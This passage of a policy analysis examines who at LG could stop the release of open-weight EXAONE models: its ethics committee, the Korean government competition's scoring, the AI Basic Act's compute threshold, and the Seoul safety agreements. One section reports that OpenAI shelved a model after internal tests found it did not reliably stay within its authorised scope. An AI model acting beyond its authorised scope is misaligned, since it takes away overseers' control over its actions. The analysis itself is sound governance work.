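A committee's decision to approve or refuse a release matters much more for open weights than for an API model. If the committee learns of a problem after release, it can have an API model switched off, but other people will already have copies of open weights.

LG already uses weaker forms of these powers elsewhere. Its project software requires a completed ethical impact assessment, which is a form of mandatory review, and its ban on C-grade training data works like a refusal.

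### The argument for the AI Ethics Committee

LG has not published a rule that gives its AI Ethics Committee release authority. Someone who reads LG's documents generously could still conclude that the committee has it, using four premises:

1. The committee makes the final decision on ethical issues.
2. Whether to release a model is an ethical issue.
3. LG releases no model until the committee has reviewed it.
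4. If the committee finds against a release, LG doesn't go ahead.

There is good evidence that the AI ethics committee makes final decisions. LG AI Research says so in its 2025 report and calls the committee the highest decision-making body. The main doubt is whether those decisions bind LG Management Development Institute, which owns the EXAONE models. The chart does not show that a committee inside the laboratory can overrule the owner.

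Some evidence suggests that a model release counts as an ethical issue. According to Digital Today, LG said when it launched the first K-EXAONE that it had verified the model's safety and reliability through the committee. This is the best public evidence that the committee has considered a particular model. Asia Business Daily's *LG EXAONE to Handle Over 10 Million Safety Reports Annually* reports that the laboratory's ethics organisation is developing a "Responsible AI" standard for every stage of the work, including model deployment.

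But a body can verify that a model is safe without deciding whether to release it. The standard was still in development in April 2026, three months after the first K-EXAONE came out. If the committee did look at the model's test results in January, it presumably saw LG's own KGC-SAFETY score. The outside test that put K-EXAONE in a high-risk group wasn't public until May.

The weakest premise is that LG releases nothing without the committee's review, because one reviewed model doesn't establish a rule. LG AI Research's announcement of K-EXAONE 2.0 has a paragraph on safety that gives the model's scores, but neither that paragraph nor the model's page mentions the committee. Companies often leave internal steps out of press releases, so the omission proves little, although LG did mention the committee in January.

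The pace of work is another reason for doubt. LG said it made the gains in K-EXAONE 2.5 in eight weeks. A committee of busy executives could review a model in that time only if it had a fixed procedure and received test results early enough to affect the release decision.

EXAONE 4.0, which later scored 58.0, is also hard to reconcile with the premise, but for a different reason. The committee either never reviewed the model or reviewed it without preventing its release. LG may have tightened its procedure since then.

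The word "final" is evidence that an adverse finding by the committee is binding. If the members include the people who run the laboratory, the finding would also bind in practice for as long as they agreed with it. But LG has not published what follows from an adverse finding, and its ordinary projects can continue without the recommended fixes. A final decision can also be mild, such as a decision that LG should publish the model with a longer list of limitations.

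All four premises have to hold, so moderate doubts add up quickly. A reader who gives them probabilities of 95, 75, 40 and 70 percent in order, each assuming the earlier ones are true, would give the conclusion a probability of about 20 percent (0.95 × 0.75 × 0.40 × 0.70). Other readers would choose other numbers, but to get much above half they would need to be fairly sure that the committee's review is mandatory, and LG has published least about that.

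Honglak Lee and Woohyung Lim run the laboratory, and together they could almost certainly keep a model private. But the ethics committee has no documented power to stop a release that the co-heads want. LG could create that power with a single sentence, such as "LG AI Research publishes no model weights without the written approval of the AI Ethics Committee."

### LG U+ and its approval step

LG's telecommunications company, LG U+, has published something closer to that sentence. Its process, which LG AI Research reproduces in the 2025 report, ends with the "Review and Approval of Deployment/Operation Suitability" of each AI service.

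Before that step, staff fill in questionnaires on a service's risks, opportunities and effects on individuals and society, and the business department goes through the 40-item checklist.

On paper, this is a real approval power, since a service can't launch until someone approves it. LG AI Research shouldn't copy two of its features for open models. The business department that wants the service also completes the checklist, and the final decision weighs the test results together with the opportunities. That makes sense for a customer-service bot, where a large saving may justify a small risk of rude answers. It would be a bad way to decide on a model that might help someone make a nerve agent, because the commercial benefit of a strong model will nearly always look large.

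LG U+ published this approval step before its ethics committee had started work. LG AI Research has a committee but has not published an approval step. LG U+ also runs its services itself, so it can switch one off if the approval was a mistake.

### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

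The case shows that even a company under heavy commercial pressure can put a finding about a model's behaviour ahead of a planned release date. It doesn't show which person or body at OpenAI made the decision or whether a written rule required it, so it is better evidence of willingness than of a procedure. OpenAI also had an easier choice than LG would have. It could keep selling GPT-6 Astra while it worked on the successor, and the public would hardly notice a missing version number, whereas LG's most important models are due for a government evaluation.

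### The government project behind K-EXAONE 2.0

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT runs a competition to develop foundation models with domestic technology, so that the country depends less on foreign ones. Five teams started in 2025. The first round left three, and a second-chance contest added a fourth, the start-up Motif Technologies. The Korea Times' *LG unveils 750 bil.-parameter frontier AI model K-EXAONE 2.0* (2026) reported that LG intended to submit the model to the competition.

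LG published the weights on 31 July 2026. On 18 August the ministry announced that LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage had passed the second round and Motif had not. Each of the three now gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 processors, up from 768 in the first half of the year. Renting that many for six months costs about 40 billion won per team, according to a ministry official quoted in Seoul Shinmun's *한국 대표 독파모, LG·SK·업스테이지 3파전…모티프 탈락* (2026).

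The scoring shows what the ministry asked for. The table's figures come from 서 (2026), *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*.

| Part of the evaluation | Points available | Highest score | Average of the four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| International benchmarks (Artificial Analysis) | 25 | Motif, 11.9 | 9.48 |
| Benchmarks by a Korean state agency | 15 | SK Telecom, 13.4 | 13.05 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | LG, 29.5 | 28.75 |
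| 49 professional users | 15 | SK Telecom, 11.6 | 10.53 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | LG, 7.6 | 7.03 |

Safety appears by name only once, as one of seven fields in the Korean agency's benchmark, alongside mathematics, knowledge, long texts, reliability, Korean and following instructions. If the seven fields count equally, safety was worth about 2.1 points out of 100. The best team on this benchmark scored only 0.35 points above the average, so the benchmark hardly separated the four teams.

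Two points could still have mattered because the scores were close. The averages in the table add up to 68.84, so the four companies' totals add up to about 275.4. According to 이, SK Telecom scored 70.6 and Upstage 69.9, which leaves about 134.9 for LG and Motif together. LG finished third, so it must have scored between about 67.4 and 69.9 and beaten Motif by less than five points. A model that failed every safety question might therefore have lost its place, as might one that was slightly worse at mathematics.

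OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로* reported that the experts marked LG well for managing AI risks, along with its international partnerships and its work on agents. LG's ethics work has therefore probably helped it in the competition, which is a useful incentive. But the experts were rewarding good management in general and weren't checking whether the model was below a danger level.

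The ministry has one pass-or-fail criterion, a minimum standard of originality, which the experts checked alongside their scoring. Naver's team failed it in the first round for using borrowed components and had to leave the project. A dangerous model would have lost a team only a few points.

### The change of licence

It is unclear how much the project pushed LG to adopt Apache 2.0 for K-EXAONE 2.0. The first K-EXAONE passed the first round under LG's own licence, so a standard open-source licence can't have been a strict condition then. But openness was clearly part of the project's purpose. OhmyNews reported that Hugging Face considered the project a good example of government-led open-source policy. Of the experts' 35 points, 15 were for a model's wider effects and the team's plans to contribute. A licence that lets any Korean company build on the model would be an obvious way to earn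 some of those 15.

The ministry didn't need public weights to run its tests. LG was finishing a hosted platform where evaluators could try the model, and outside testers can run most benchmarks through an API. Unless the project's rules forbade it, LG could have submitted K-EXAONE 2.0 through an API on 31 July and published the weights a month or two later. That would have given outside testers time to look for serious problems while LG could still act on them.

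### Who could have refused

| Who | Could they have stopped the release of K-EXAONE 2.0? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The two co-heads | Almost certainly | They run the laboratory |
| LG Management Development Institute | Probably | It owns the EXAONE models |
| AI Ethics Committee | Possibly | Final decisions on ethical issues |
| Lawyers who check training data | Only over the data | LG's ban on C-grade datasets |
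| AI Safety Task Force and red teamers | Not by any published rule | They find and fix problems |
| Ministry of Science and ICT | Only indirectly | It could have eliminated the team |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | No | It can test a model and publish the result |

The people with the clearest power to stop a release also had the strongest reasons to go ahead. When LG passed the second round, Lim said that making the model much larger was a strategic choice LG had to make, because small models alone would not close the gap with the big foreign companies. He added that the modest gains over the first model were part of a necessary technical test, as 박 (2026) reported in *'K-엑사원' 독파모 3차수 진출…LG "글로벌 프런티어 AI 도전"*. This is a reasonable account of how to build a frontier model, but it also suggests how hard it would have been for a committee to ask him for another two months.

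The ministry could have required a dangerous-capability evaluation before accepting a model, and LG would almost certainly have done one. But the ministry also wants strong Korean models to be widely used. Other parts of the government are also customers. LG says that EXAONE 4.5 will analyse more than 39,000 public safety reports a day for the interior ministry and that the food and drug ministry will use it in reviewing new medicines. These ministries can refuse to use a model in their own offices, but that doesn't affect anyone who downloads it.

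### After the weights are public

LG or Hugging Face could take down the K-EXAONE 2.0 page, but the Apache licence lets people who already have copies pass them on, so a withdrawal would achieve less the more copies there are. EXAONE 4.0 passed 500,000 downloads in two weeks, while the K-EXAONE 2.0 page showed 3,334 over a month. K-EXAONE 2.0 is also larger, and LG's instructions for running it use sixteen high-end processors. Quick withdrawal would therefore work better for K-EXAONE 2.0 than for a small model, but one person could undo it by reposting the files. A determined attacker would also be more likely than an ordinary user to have kept a copy.

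LG can still restrict or withdraw K-EXAONE 2.5, because it offers the model only through an API. Cho Hyun-jik of the EXAONE Lab said that LG would keep showing intermediate versions of its models. With little extra work, LG could make this practice a safety stage by offering each model through the API first, watching for misuse, and publishing the weights only after the committee has approved the results in writing.

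### The deadline in February

The ministry plans to choose the last two teams in February 2027, which explains why Lim wants a frontier-level model by January. It will then invite the winners, before any others, to join a frontier AI development programme in which the state plans to invest about 5 trillion won, according to 이. That is more than a hundred times the cost of LG's processors for the current six months.

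LG most needs to improve in automation and tool use, where extra ability is most likely to be dangerous. It scored lowest of the four teams on benchmarks in the second round, although it came first with the experts and the public. LG responded with K-EXAONE 2.5, which made large gains in both areas. If a tester finds in January that the new model can break into well-defended systems, LG will have about a month to choose between publishing it, submitting it through an API and dropping out of the competition.

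The ministry has time to make that choice easier. *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) collects proposals for the third round from academics and people in the industry. Most wanted a wider range of benchmarks, clearer measures of usability and more help for eliminated teams. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University suggested treating an outside index as a pass-or-fail test or giving it a small weight, so that teams would stop optimising for a foreign leaderboard.

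A pass-or-fail test would suit safety better. The ministry could ask the Korea AI Safety Institute to run the unpublished ROK-FORTRESS tasks and a set of dangerous-capability tests on each finalist, then let a team that failed submit its model through an API without losing points. Laboratories would then have less reason to hide problems they found. Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister in charge, has said there is broad agreement on redesigning the project and moving away from picking a few winners, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *독파모, LG·SK·업스테이지 ‘3파전’*. A redesign would be a good time to add this rule.

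### What Korean law requires

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of very large AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. These duties apply once cumulative training compute reaches 10²⁶ operations, and the ministry can set further criteria. The act doesn't require developers to ask for permission before releasing a model, even above that threshold.

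K-EXAONE 2.0 is very probably below the threshold. A B200 processor can do about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training. Running nonstop at full speed for six months, the 768 processors that the state provided would have done about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a quarter of the threshold. Processors run well below full speed in real training, but LG also has processors of its own, which this estimate leaves out.

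A second estimate gives the same result. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of one). With 37 billion active parameters, LG would need to train on about 450 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion for its V3 model, about a thirtieth of that. Reinforcement learning after the main run adds to the total, but it would have to add a very large amount of compute to reach the threshold.

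The January model could get closer, but the state's processors would supply only about 6 × 10²⁵ operations even if they ran perfectly for all of 2026. The act's strictest duties may therefore not apply to a model that LG calls frontier-level. LG could follow them anyway, since it already claims to identify and reduce risks.

Even if the duties applied, the maximum fine under the act would be only 30 million won, less than a thousandth of what six months of LG's state-funded processors cost. The science ministry enforces the duties and also runs the foundation-model project, so it would be enforcing them against models it had paid for.

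### The two Seoul agreements

LG did not sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, one of two similarly named agreements that governments and companies produced at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Companies that signed promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its severe risks below set thresholds.

LG AI Research did join the other agreement, the Seoul AI Business Pledge, with 13 other companies, including Naver, Samsung Electronics, Google and OpenAI. Naver and Samsung signed both agreements. The pledge is a general statement about responsible development, innovation and sharing the benefits of AI. It contains no threshold and no promise to hold a model back, so LG could publish any model without breaking it.

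LG may be absent from the stricter list because, in May 2024, it had not yet published any EXAONE weights and its models attracted little attention outside Korea. It now publishes far larger models than it did in 2024, and could make the same promise without waiting for another summit.
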